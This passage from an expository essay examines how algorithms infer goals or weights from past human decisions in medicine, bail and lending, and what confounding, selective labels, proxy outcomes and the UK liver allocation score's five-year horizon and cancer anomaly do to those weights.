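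Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this doesn't help. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra characters, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is longer than the degenerate explanations, because it must specify how strong each bias is.

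The result rules out learning goals from behaviour alone, but we can also use assumptions about people. For example, few people would believe that a hospital's doctors always do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people routinely judge each other's goals and often reach the same judgement. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An algorithm also needs such assumptions, and someone has to choose them.

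*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on examples where both the behaviour and the goal are known. It treats actions as evidence of a goal, without assuming they are the best way to achieve it. A hospital could use this method only if some of its doctors had already stated their goals precisely.

### Inferring only the trade-off

A more modest approach is to let experts name the outcomes, predict those outcomes from records, and use past decisions only to learn how much each outcome counts. Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, do this for a choice between two treatments with two outcomes, Y and Z. They assume that the aim is to maximise

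ωY + (1 − ω)Z

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. They also assume that clinicians try to maximise this sum but sometimes fail, and they estimate how often clinicians succeed.

The computer first fits a model that predicts both outcomes for each patient under each treatment. Then, for each of many values of ω, it finds the best treatment for every patient and checks how well a model of clinicians' success explains their actual choices.

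In an invented example, a drug relieves depression but worsens mania. For the 40 patients in group A, it improves depression by 3 points and worsens mania by 1. For the 60 patients in group B, it improves depression by 1 point and worsens mania by 2. The doctors gave it to 32 patients in group A and 12 in group B.

| Weight on depression | Who should get the drug | Decisions that match |
|---|---|---|
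| Below 0.25 | Nobody | 56 |
| 0.25 to 0.67 | Group A | 80 |
| Above 0.67 | Everybody | 44 |

The best fit is a weight between 0.25 and 0.67 and doctors who are right 80% of the time. A program that uses such a weight would treat everyone in group A and nobody in group B, correcting the 20% of decisions that the doctors got wrong. This is an important advantage over fitting weights to patients' features, because the drug's effects come from outcome records, so the doctors' occasional mistakes don't become part of the reward.

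In simulations where the assumptions hold, the method works well. With 500 patients, a true weight of 0.25, and clinicians who were right only 60% of the time, the average estimate was 0.23. The resulting policy scored 1.88, compared with 0.37 for the clinicians and 1.90 for the best possible policy. With 100 patients, the estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.22, but this fell to 0.06 when clinicians were right 80% of the time.

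The method also requires that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment, and that unrecorded differences between patients don't confound the results.

### Antidepressants for bipolar disorder

Luckett and colleagues applied the method to an observational part of STEP-BD, a large study of bipolar disorder in the United States. The decision was whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and the outcomes were scores for depression and mania, where lower is better. The patient features were age and any history of substance abuse.

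| Policy | Depression | Mania | Weight on depression | Estimated share of clinicians' decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 2.480 | 0.868 | | |
| Same weight for all patients | 2.351 | 0.867 | 0.115 | 40.3% |
| Weight varies between patients | 2.297 | 0.838 | 0.173 on average | 40.5% |

The estimates in the last column are no better than a coin toss, which contradicts the idea that clinicians are right often enough to learn from. This can happen because the formula doesn't require clinicians to be right more often than wrong. When the chance of being right is the same for every patient, the fit depends only on how far the share of matching decisions is from 50%, so a weight that matches 40.3% of decisions fits as well as one that matches 59.7%. The computer chose a weight that clinicians mostly acted against, a milder form of the case where doctors always make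 the worst choice. Requiring a success rate above 50% would prevent this, but the best remaining weight would then match fewer than 60% of decisions.

The fitted policies still did better than standard care on both outcomes. They would be preferable whatever the weight is, so the improvement supports the predictions of outcomes much more than the inferred trade-off. Even the predictions are open to doubt, because clinicians presumably also considered how depressed a patient was at the time, and the main analysis adjusted only for age and substance abuse.

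The varying weights are hard to believe as measures of what patients want. The fitted formula gives depression a weight of about 0.14 for a 40-year-old without a history of substance abuse and more than 0.99 for a 40-year-old with one. Luckett and colleagues report strong statistical evidence that preferences differ between patients (p < 0.001). But patients with a history of substance abuse who took antidepressants appeared to have worse symptoms of both depression and mania. If the drugs caused this, withholding them was best at any weight, so decisions about these patients can't show how anyone trades one outcome against the other. Clinicians may also have treated these patients differently because they feared misuse of the drugs, which would appear in the model as a difference in preferences.

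### Testing what the method has learned

The most direct way to test the inferred weights would be to ask the clinicians or teachers who made the decisions how they trade off the outcomes, and compare their answers with the weights. Recent studies have mostly taken other approaches. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns a reward from clinical narratives, which may bring the reward closer to what clinicians say than treatment records alone would.

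*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) used a real class to test a tutoring policy learned from demonstrations. Students using tutoring software chose how to work on each problem, and the policy intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. These students scored significantly higher on the final test than students whose software used expert-designed formats without adaptive guidance. The policy also overrode students' choices less than half as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on far more data.

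This shows that a policy learned from demonstrations can beat one that experts design by hand, at least when the experts' policy doesn't adapt to the student. Because the test measured what students learned, it doesn't show that the inferred reward matches what teachers want.

The quality of the demonstrations seems to matter a lot. Islam found that adding weaker demonstrations made the results worse unless the program was also given information about how good each one was. *Smart Imitator* takes a similar approach in medicine, sorting clinicians' policies into optimal, suboptimal and nonoptimal before it fits a reward. Ranking makes the method depend less on typical past practice. But it requires a measure of quality, so somebody must already have stated a goal or chosen an outcome that represents it.

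### The same loss with a different teacher

The potentials for heart allocation also come from imitation, but the program imitates the hindsight planner instead of doctors. The listwise loss used to fit them is the negative logarithm of the maximum-entropy formula for a single choice. If the planner's forecasts were right, weights fitted this way would put frail patients first in the frail and robust example, even though the doctors preferred robust ones.

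## How to tell whether weights track the goal or repeat past practice

The hindsight planner's forecasts come from records that past practice helped create, so a computer can repeat past practice even if it never copies a doctor's choice.

As a working definition, fitted weights track the goal if they meet two conditions. First, apart from chance, the weights would have been the same if past practice had been different with the same patients. Second, acting on the weights improves results on the goal in new data. Both conditions are necessary. A rule that gives every patient a weight of 1 meets the first, because past practice doesn't affect it, but it helps nobody. Weights copied from unusually good doctors would meet the second, but they would have been different with different doctors. Evidence for the first condition is always indirect, because nobody can rerun history under another policy.

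### When treated patients were already different

Suppose the robust patients in the example are a mixture. The stronger half would live 11 years untreated and 13 treated, and the weaker half 5 years untreated and 7 treated. The averages are still 8 and 10, and treatment still adds 2 years for each of them. Doctors can see who is stronger, but the records don't include it. The hospital's estimate of the gain then depends on whom the doctors treated:

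| Robust patients who got the treatment | Average survival of the treated | Average survival of the untreated | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger half | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Half of them, at random | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The weaker half | 7 | 11 | −4 |

If the doctors treat frail patients at random, their apparent gain is 6 − 2 = 4, which is correct. But if the doctors treat only the stronger of the robust patients, the fitted weights are 8 for robust and 4 for frail, and this confounding leads the computer to choose the wrong group.

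Recording strength would not be enough to correct this. In the first row, every strong patient got the treatment and no weak patient did, so the hospital cannot compare treated and untreated patients of the same strength. If the doctors had treated 90% of the strong patients and 10% of the weak ones, the hospital could make that comparison and would find a gain of 2 in both groups. Every kind of patient needs some chance of each option, a requirement statisticians call overlap.

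Zilberstein and colleagues warn that systemic bias in the heart transplant registry could carry over into their forecasts. US policy gives priority to the sickest patients, which may cause an error in the opposite direction from the one in the first row. If patients who keep waiting are healthier than those who leave the list for a transplant, forecasts of survival without a transplant will be too long, and the estimated gains from a transplant will be too small.

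### Outcomes that nobody could record

Confounding distorts a comparison between two recorded outcomes, but sometimes one of the two is missing. In the United States, judges decide whether arrested people await trial at home or in jail. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing that person. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The labels are the outcomes a computer learns from, and they are selective because earlier human decisions determined which of them exist.

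Suppose judges release defendants with long criminal records only if a relative comes to court and promises to look after them, and nearly all of these defendants return for trial. If the court data leaves out the relative, a model trained on that data will not link a long criminal record to a higher risk of missing trial. It would then recommend releasing the defendants whom judges had good reason to jail.

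D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem at a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower defaulted. But if the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this problem occurs in many fields, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

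In kidney exchange, past matching also affects which patients have a recorded result. Durvasula, Srinivasan and Dickerson (2022), in *Forecasting Patient Outcomes in Kidney Exchange*, fitted forecasts to simulated patients who had left the exchange, with or without a transplant. After 1,000 days, 32% of these departed patients could accept a type A kidney, compared with 24% of new arrivals. After 50,000 days, 22% of departed patients could. The gap shrinks because patients who are difficult to match eventually leave too. Although 50,000 days is 137 years, the smaller simulated exchanges came close to closing the gap in about 11 years, when departures had reached 87% to 95% of arrivals. Even an exchange that has run for a long time has no record of how long a kidney would have lasted in a patient who never got one.

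One response is to ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome. The study assesses forecasts in the usual way for patients whose outcome is certain, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened for the rest. This is better than ignoring those patients, but matching the guesses shows only that a forecast agrees with experts.

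### Health costs and health needs

Complete records can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but the score predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

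The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The score was accurate about costs, which were roughly the same for Black and White patients with the same score. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The score did not use race as an input, but the costs used to train it already reflected unequal care. If the health system had spent equally on equally ill patients, the same method would have produced different weights.

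Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new scores on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome. The table describes the patients with the highest 3% of scores.

| Outcome the score predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
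| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. In a separate simulation with the original score, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score probably couldn't raise it that much, because it would have to predict illnesses, while the simulation used the ones patients turned out to have.

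The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that predicts a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The corrected outcome is closer to the goal, but illness is still a stand-in for benefit. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. Checking this assumption would require estimating how much each patient gains from the programme, and confounding could distort those estimates.

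### When the learned policy creates the records

Once a bank or hospital adopts fitted weights, those weights become the past practice that shapes its next records. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that refitting on accepted cases alone can then produce weights as wrong as the limits on them allow.

Their example can be told in terms of loans. Type A applicants make up 90% of the population and type B the other 10%, and all would repay. The score is −w for type A and +w for type B, where w is between 0 and some maximum, and a higher score means a higher predicted chance of repayment. The lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0. If the lender starts with w = 0, everyone gets a loan. Refitting then leaves w at 0, because raising it would make the predictions worse for the larger group. If the lender starts with any w above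 0, only type B applicants get loans. They all repay, so refitting raises w to its maximum, and type A applicants never get a loan. The applicants and the fitting method are the same in both cases, so the final weight depends only on the lender's first policy.

Valdrighi and colleagues keep the rejected applicants in the data. The lender sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each one, and the computer fits the score to a pessimistic estimate within those limits. This keeps each new score within a known distance of the one that complete data would give. The distance is smaller if the limits are narrow or the lender rejects few people. The lender can always use limits of 0 and 100%, but this weakens the guarantee. In a simulated lending market, the method did about as well as refitting with complete data.

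Checking whether forecasts remain accurate may not reveal such a problem. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that frail patients will die soon, so doctors give the treatment to others. The frail patients then live 2 years instead of 6, which seems to confirm the forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes formally which models can harm a group of patients in this way and still predict well. It also shows that if a model's forecasts match average results both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing. A useful warning of early death may turn out to be wrong because doctors act on it.

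### Refitting under different rules

A change in the rules makes it easy to test whether past practice affects the weights. In 2018, for example, the United States replaced its three priority tiers for patients waiting for a heart transplant with six. The registry used for the heart forecasts covers both systems. An analyst could fit one set of forecasts to the years before the change and another to the years after it, then compare the predicted gains for the same patients.

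If the doctors in the example had treated the stronger robust patients under the old rules and the weaker ones under the new rules, the apparent gain would fall from 8 to −4. Neither figure is right, but the drop would reveal a problem. A smaller difference would be harder to interpret, because medicine also changes over time. Similar results under both sets of rules would be reassuring only about habits that changed between them. If the doctors had treated the stronger half in both periods, the apparent gain would be 8 both times, and the comparison would miss the error.

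### Strict and lenient judges

Sometimes chance leads to different treatment for similar people. In New York City, the judge in a bail case depends on who is working that day, and some judges release far more defendants than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this natural experiment to compare judges with a model that predicts whether a defendant will miss court, the only risk the city's judges were supposed to consider by law. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013.

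The comparison, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, needs only recorded outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 10 with the highest predicted risk, and counts how many of the other 80 missed court. The analyst then compares this count with the number who missed court among the strict judge's 80.

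Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of defendants in order of the model's predicted risk, highest first, would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%. The model could also have matched the judges' 18.7% reduction by jailing only 6.3 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient judges did. This comparison is good evidence that the model serves the goal better than the judges did, because it doesn't require guesses about what the defendants they jailed would have done if released.

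Kleinberg and colleagues also estimate that the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people overall. This estimate relies on a stronger assumption because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes for these people using the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. The estimate would be too optimistic if the judges had seen warning signs that weren't in the records, though the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about such signs.

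Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2025) apply the same idea to organs in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, estimating the life-years gained from deceased donors' kidneys. Patients with better prospects may be more likely to get a transplant, so the researchers use quasi-experimental variation, meaning differences in treatment that arise for reasons unrelated to those prospects. For example, one of two similar patients might get a kidney sooner only because a suitable donor happened to die that week.

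Agarwal and colleagues found that the allocation system in use gained an average of 9.29 life-years, 1.75 more than random allocation. The maximum was 14.08, so the system achieved about 27% of the possible improvement over random allocation.

Natural experiments provide evidence only about people whose treatment depends partly on luck. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, comparing strict and lenient judges can't show what those defendants would have done if released.

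### What a randomised trial can show

The most direct test of whether weights advance the goal is to let the learned policy decide a random half of cases, continue past practice in the other half, and compare the outcomes. Courts and hospitals may not be able to do this, because the law or the risks require a person to decide. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore randomised whether the person deciding saw a risk score's recommendation. In their study, a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, chose between cash bail and release without payment for people who had been arrested, and saw the recommendation for a random selection of them.

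| | Judge didn't see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both chose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge chose release, score chose bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose bail, score chose release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge and score both chose bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

When the judge saw the recommendation, agreement with it rose from about 70% to 75%, but the judge's decisions didn't improve significantly. Following the score alone would have led to significantly more errors, whether the aim was to predict missed court dates or new violent crimes. In particular, the score recommended bail for more people who would not have caused trouble.

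This study and the New York study tested different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. The Dane County score used only age and a few facts about criminal history. It recommended bail in 36.5% of the cases in the first column, while the judge required it in 25.2%, so Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score's ranking and its cut-off together. Kleinberg and colleagues tested only the ranking, by comparing policies that jail equal numbers. The Dane County score might have done better with a more lenient cut-off.

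Even a successful trial wouldn't show that the weights are independent of past practice. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, then simulated releasing defendants, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to release. This model did much better than the real judges, apparently because it left out their reactions to irrelevant details. A court that adopted it could reduce missed court dates while still making any mistakes that most of its judges shared.

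Randomising the treatments in the fitting data provides better protection, because chance then decides who gets which treatment. The short-video platform did this by giving users random ranking weights, though only within the range it chose to try.

### Putting limits on the error

If a trial isn't possible, an analyst can calculate how large an unrecorded difference between patients would have to be to change the decision. In the example, the apparent gain for robust patients is 8 years. If the treated ones would have lived d years longer than the untreated ones even without treatment, the true gain is 8 − d. Since frail patients gain 4 years, robust patients should come first only if d is less than 4. The hospital doesn't know that d is actually 6, but its doctors might remember that they picked the strongest patients and say that a difference of four years is quite plausible.

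A similar calculation can bound the effect of missing outcomes. In 9.4% of the unseen cases in Dane County, the judge required bail although the score favoured release. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved if released without payment. These cases make the score's error rate 9.4 percentage points higher than the judge's if all of them would have caused trouble, and 9.4 points lower if none would have. The comparison is therefore uncertain by 18.8 points, if both kinds of error count equally. D'Amour explains that Ben-Michael and colleagues can narrow this range by combining both groups in the trial, because the judge's decisions in each group reveal some outcomes that are missing in the other.

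*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how well an algorithm could do on both fairness and accuracy when some outcomes are missing. If past decision-makers saw more than the records contain, the data generally support only a range of answers. To get a single answer, the analyst has to assume overlap and also assume that chance alone determines which outcomes are missing among people with the same recorded facts.

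A policy can also do well on average and fail badly for a few people. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range within which the average loss in the worst cases could fall, given the available outcomes. It also ranks missing outcomes by how much collecting each one would narrow that range relative to its cost. A lender could use this ranking to decide which of the applicants it would normally refuse should get a trial loan.

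### Agreement and disagreement with experts

Agreement with experienced doctors provides no independent support for the weights if the doctors' past choices shaped the data used to learn them. For example, the confounded weights of 8 and 4 favour robust patients, and doctors who had always preferred such patients would agree with them.

Agreement among experts is also ambiguous. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. This makes sense if they agree because of their expertise, but the doctors in the example could agree perfectly because they all learned the same habit. The paper therefore suggests using the method only for evaluation when it isn't clear that consistent decisions are correct.

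In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors reviewed many patients before enrolment, so they had a chance to correct the cost score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. A hospital that judged the score against its doctors' decisions would have found little racial bias in it.

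When the weights and the experts disagree, the weights may be wrong, the experts may be wrong, or the experts may have another goal. Only outcomes can help distinguish the first two. New York judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court, so the model's high risk predictions were justified. In Dane County, the outcomes favoured the judge.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether judges had other goals by checking whether the model did worse than the judges on anything else they might care about. The model's policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and a version of it could also reduce racial disparities in jail. These results make it harder to defend the judges' choices as a deliberate trade-off.

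Agarwal and colleagues found that achieving most of the possible gain in life-years from kidney transplants requires giving the kidneys to relatively healthy patients, who would live longer than others even without a transplant. Weights that track life-years would therefore often lead to different choices from those of doctors whose goal is to treat the sickest patients first.

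## The UK liver transplant score: learned weights in use

Since 20 March 2018, the United Kingdom has offered many of its donated livers through the *National Liver Offering Scheme*, which ranks patients by a learned estimate of benefit. Before then, each donor hospital belonged to the zone of one transplant centre, and that centre had the first chance to choose a patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, expected the new scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

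### How the score works

When a liver arrives, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient on the main list:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both forecasts count only the next five years, so neither can be more than 1,826 days. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Hospitals send regular updates on their patients, so a score can change while the patient waits.

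Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two models behind the score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. Both learned their weights from the UK's transplant registry. The heart researchers used the same two-model method, with regression models of the same family.

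The score decides only some cases. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. Hospitals choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. The scheme also sets aside a random 10% of the livers that reach the main list for "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that can make life miserable without an immediate risk of death. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, patients selected by the score received 2,389 livers in the first seven and a half years, compared with 6,623 transplants of all kinds.

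### Five years instead of a lifetime

The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients, as in this invented example:

| Patient | Years untreated | Years treated | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 33 | 30 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 4 |

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the scheme's developers chose the five-year limit because they had records for that long and could not readily get longer ones. A patient group had warned in 2015, well before the launch, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

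The limit also makes the second model almost irrelevant. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a liver transplant, so the forecast with a transplant is around 4.5 years for most groups. If it were the same for everyone, the score would be a constant minus expected survival without a transplant, and it would rank patients only by how soon they were likely to die without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers had presented forecasting survival after transplant as a main reason to adopt it.

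Modelling based on synthetic data and 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit shows how much this matters. All the patients were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. UKELD measures the severity of liver disease, mainly from blood tests, and most patients need a score of at least 49 to join the list.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
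| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill by this measure, but the older patients' median score was almost twice as high. The groups' forecasts with a transplant differ by 26 days and their forecasts without one by 598 days, so the waiting-list model accounts for about 96% of the gap. The scores used in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries favoured neither age group.

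### Tests before the launch

Allen and colleagues tested the method on patients whose records the models had not learned from. They simulated who would have received each liver if patients were ranked by the waiting-list forecast alone, by the post-transplant forecast alone, or by the difference between the two (the benefit). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most life-years in a comparison that also included the existing allocation by hospitals.

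Like the heart simulator, a test of this kind has no record of what would have happened to patients whose treatment it changes. It also can't count years of life that its forecasts don't cover. A benefit rule could therefore gain more years than the alternative over a five-year period but fewer over patients' whole lives.

### Deaths and transplants since 2018

The ninety-month review compares adults who joined the list before and after the launch, leaving out the most urgent cases. Within a year of joining, 10.9% of the 2,808 who joined in the three years to March 2017 had died or left the list because their condition had worsened, compared with 8.6% of the 6,238 who joined between March 2018 and September 2024. The rate varied between 6% and 12% from year to year and was highest for people who joined in the first year of the pandemic. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering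 Scheme Seventy-Eight Month Review* gives the same range.

The share of patients who had a transplant within a year went down from 67% to 64%, so more transplants can't explain the fall in deaths. This suggests that livers went to people at greater risk. But part of the improvement is only a delay, because more patients were still waiting after a year (22%, compared with 17%) and some of them died later. After two years, 11.1% of patients had died or become too ill, compared with 12.9% before the scheme.

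Survival one year after transplant did not change significantly, so giving livers to people at greater risk doesn't seem to have caused more early deaths after surgery. But the review covers only that first year, which is far too short to show whether the livers now add more years of life. The evidence that they do is much weaker than the evidence that fewer people die on the waiting list.

The fall in deaths may not be entirely due to the weights. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the UK began offering livers nationally instead of regionally at the same time, which would have helped very ill patients in areas with few donors. A national scheme that ranked patients by UKELD might have achieved some of the same reduction.

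The results differ greatly by age. These figures are averages of the review's quarterly percentages, for the same two periods:

| Age | Transplant within a year, before | Transplant within a year, after | Died or too ill within a year, before | Died or too ill within a year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–39 | 62% | 53% | 6% | 8% |
| 40–49 | 69% | 53% | 10% | 8% |
| 50–59 | 68% | 65% | 11% | 9% |
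| 60 or over | 69% | 73% | 14% | 9% |

Patients under 50 became much less likely to get a transplant within a year, and patients over 60 became slightly more likely. The death rate had been more than twice as high in the oldest group as in the youngest, then became almost equal. The fall in the death rate among patients over 60 is too large to be chance, but the rise among those under 40 could be, because each quarter's figure covers only about 30 people.

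These figures include livers that hospitals allocated themselves, so they probably understate the effect of the score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. About half of the patients in their thirties and forties still had a transplant within a year, and some of them received livers that hospitals could give to anyone. In its statement *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, calls these livers a lifeline for some of its patients.

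### Why younger patients wait longer

Some of the shift follows from the goal of reducing deaths on the waiting list. Before 2018, patients over 60 had transplants at least as often as younger patients but died more often while waiting. Since UKELD was the same across ages in Edinburgh, age probably carries information about risk that UKELD misses. A scheme that aims to prevent deaths on the list should use that information, even if younger patients then wait longer.

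Maximising life-years can also justify making younger patients wait. In the example above, the 30-year-old would gain 30 years from a transplant now, but might gain nearly as many from another liver next year, by which time the 65-year-old would be dead. Treating the older patient first could then give the larger total, as in the example of two patients and two hearts. The score would also favour the older patient here, but not for this reason, because it has no term for the chance of a later liver. The argument fails if livers are so scarce that the younger patient keeps losing to new arrivals.

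Other effects are harder to justify by either goal. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes the Edinburgh modelling's conclusion that some older patients who are not ill enough to join the transplant list would rank above many younger patients with a UKELD score above 60. Two errors could contribute to this.

One error comes from the score's five-year limit on predicted survival. If a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old are equally likely to die this month, the life-years goal favours the 30-year-old, but the score counts almost none of the extra decades. This error would remain even if every forecast were right, and it doesn't depend on whom doctors treated in the past. The liver score predicts the wrong outcome, as did the US health score that predicted costs instead of illness.

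The other possible error is confounding in the forecast without a transplant, as in the heart registry. If hospitals were especially quick to treat younger patients who were getting worse, the forecast of 861 days would be too long. Nobody has established how large this effect is. An analyst could look for it by comparing hospitals that treated similar young patients at different speeds.

Removing the five-year limit would raise the scores of younger patients, and might raise them enough that deaths among older patients would increase again. A longer forecast shifts the balance between the scheme's two goals, away from people who will die soon without a transplant and towards people with many years to gain. Choosing the length is a value judgement, like choosing β in kidney exchange, but the scheme used five years because of the records available.

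The scheme's supporters can reply that fewer people die while waiting, and that it was not designed to equalise waiting times. According to the website agediscrimination.info, younger patients waited longer even before 2018. The review's figures support this for people under 40, but not for those in their forties, whose chance of a transplant within a year used to match that of patients over 60.

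### Cancer that seemed to lengthen life

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) described a different fault in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. If a patient's record changed from "no cancer" to "liver cancer" and everything else stayed the same, the computer predicted that the patient would live longer without a transplant, which lowered the patient's score. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the scheme rarely used the score to allocate livers to cancer patients for most of the first three years.

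Neither of the scheme's goals could justify this forecast. It probably arose from how patients were selected in the past. The scheme used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, each fitted to that group's records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Doctors often put cancer patients on the waiting list because of the tumour, while the liver still works fairly well, so few of them would have had blood results typical of a failing liver. Their records therefore contain little evidence about people who have both cancer and a failing liver.

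Missing interactions can't be the whole explanation, because separate models already let every factor have a different weight in patients with cancer. The scheme also lacked a reliable comparison between the two groups. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* used a single model for both groups, based on US records from 2010 to 2019. Patients with cancer had a shorter average survival without a transplant than other patients. Except among the most severely ill, they also gained more life-years from a transplant than other patients with the same severity score. US patients and rules differ from those in the UK, but these results make it unlikely that the UK forecast reflected a real advantage of having cancer.

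Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Prasad and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. This could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority. But the cancer's return should lower the forecast of survival with a transplant, and the fault was in the forecast of survival without one.

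The fault was hard to find by reading the weights, because it appeared only when someone compared the two sets of models' predictions for the same patient. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the critics, worked with his team to build a web calculator that made such comparisons easy. The health service had repeatedly told Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, that she wouldn't understand the calculation. She used the web calculator to discover how strongly age affected her score.

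### The refit of October 2022

On 4 October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant replaced the models' weights and baseline survival curves. In May 2023, it set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although this factor was statistically significant in the fit. Being in hospital is an imperfect measure of illness because it also depends on doctors' decisions and free beds.

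The patient organisations asked in 2025 whether the change had helped people with cancer. The quarterly figures in the ninety-month review suggest that it did. About 60% of the cancer patients who joined the list between March 2020 and March 2022 had a transplant within a year, compared with about 68% of those who joined from September 2022 onwards. The share among patients with chronic liver disease barely changed, from 63% to 64%, so a general recovery from the pandemic does not obviously explain the rise. But each period covers only about 330 cancer patients, so chance could explain much of it.

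In the scheme's first two years, about 74% of cancer patients had a transplant within a year, the same as before the launch, even though the score rarely selected them. Hospitals presumably gave them livers that the score did not allocate. This protected cancer patients from the worst effects of the error, but it would have made the error harder to notice in the overall results.

The refit kept the five-year limit. Refitting on new records can correct the forecast of the next five years, but it can't extend the score to later years.

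### Quality of life and appeals

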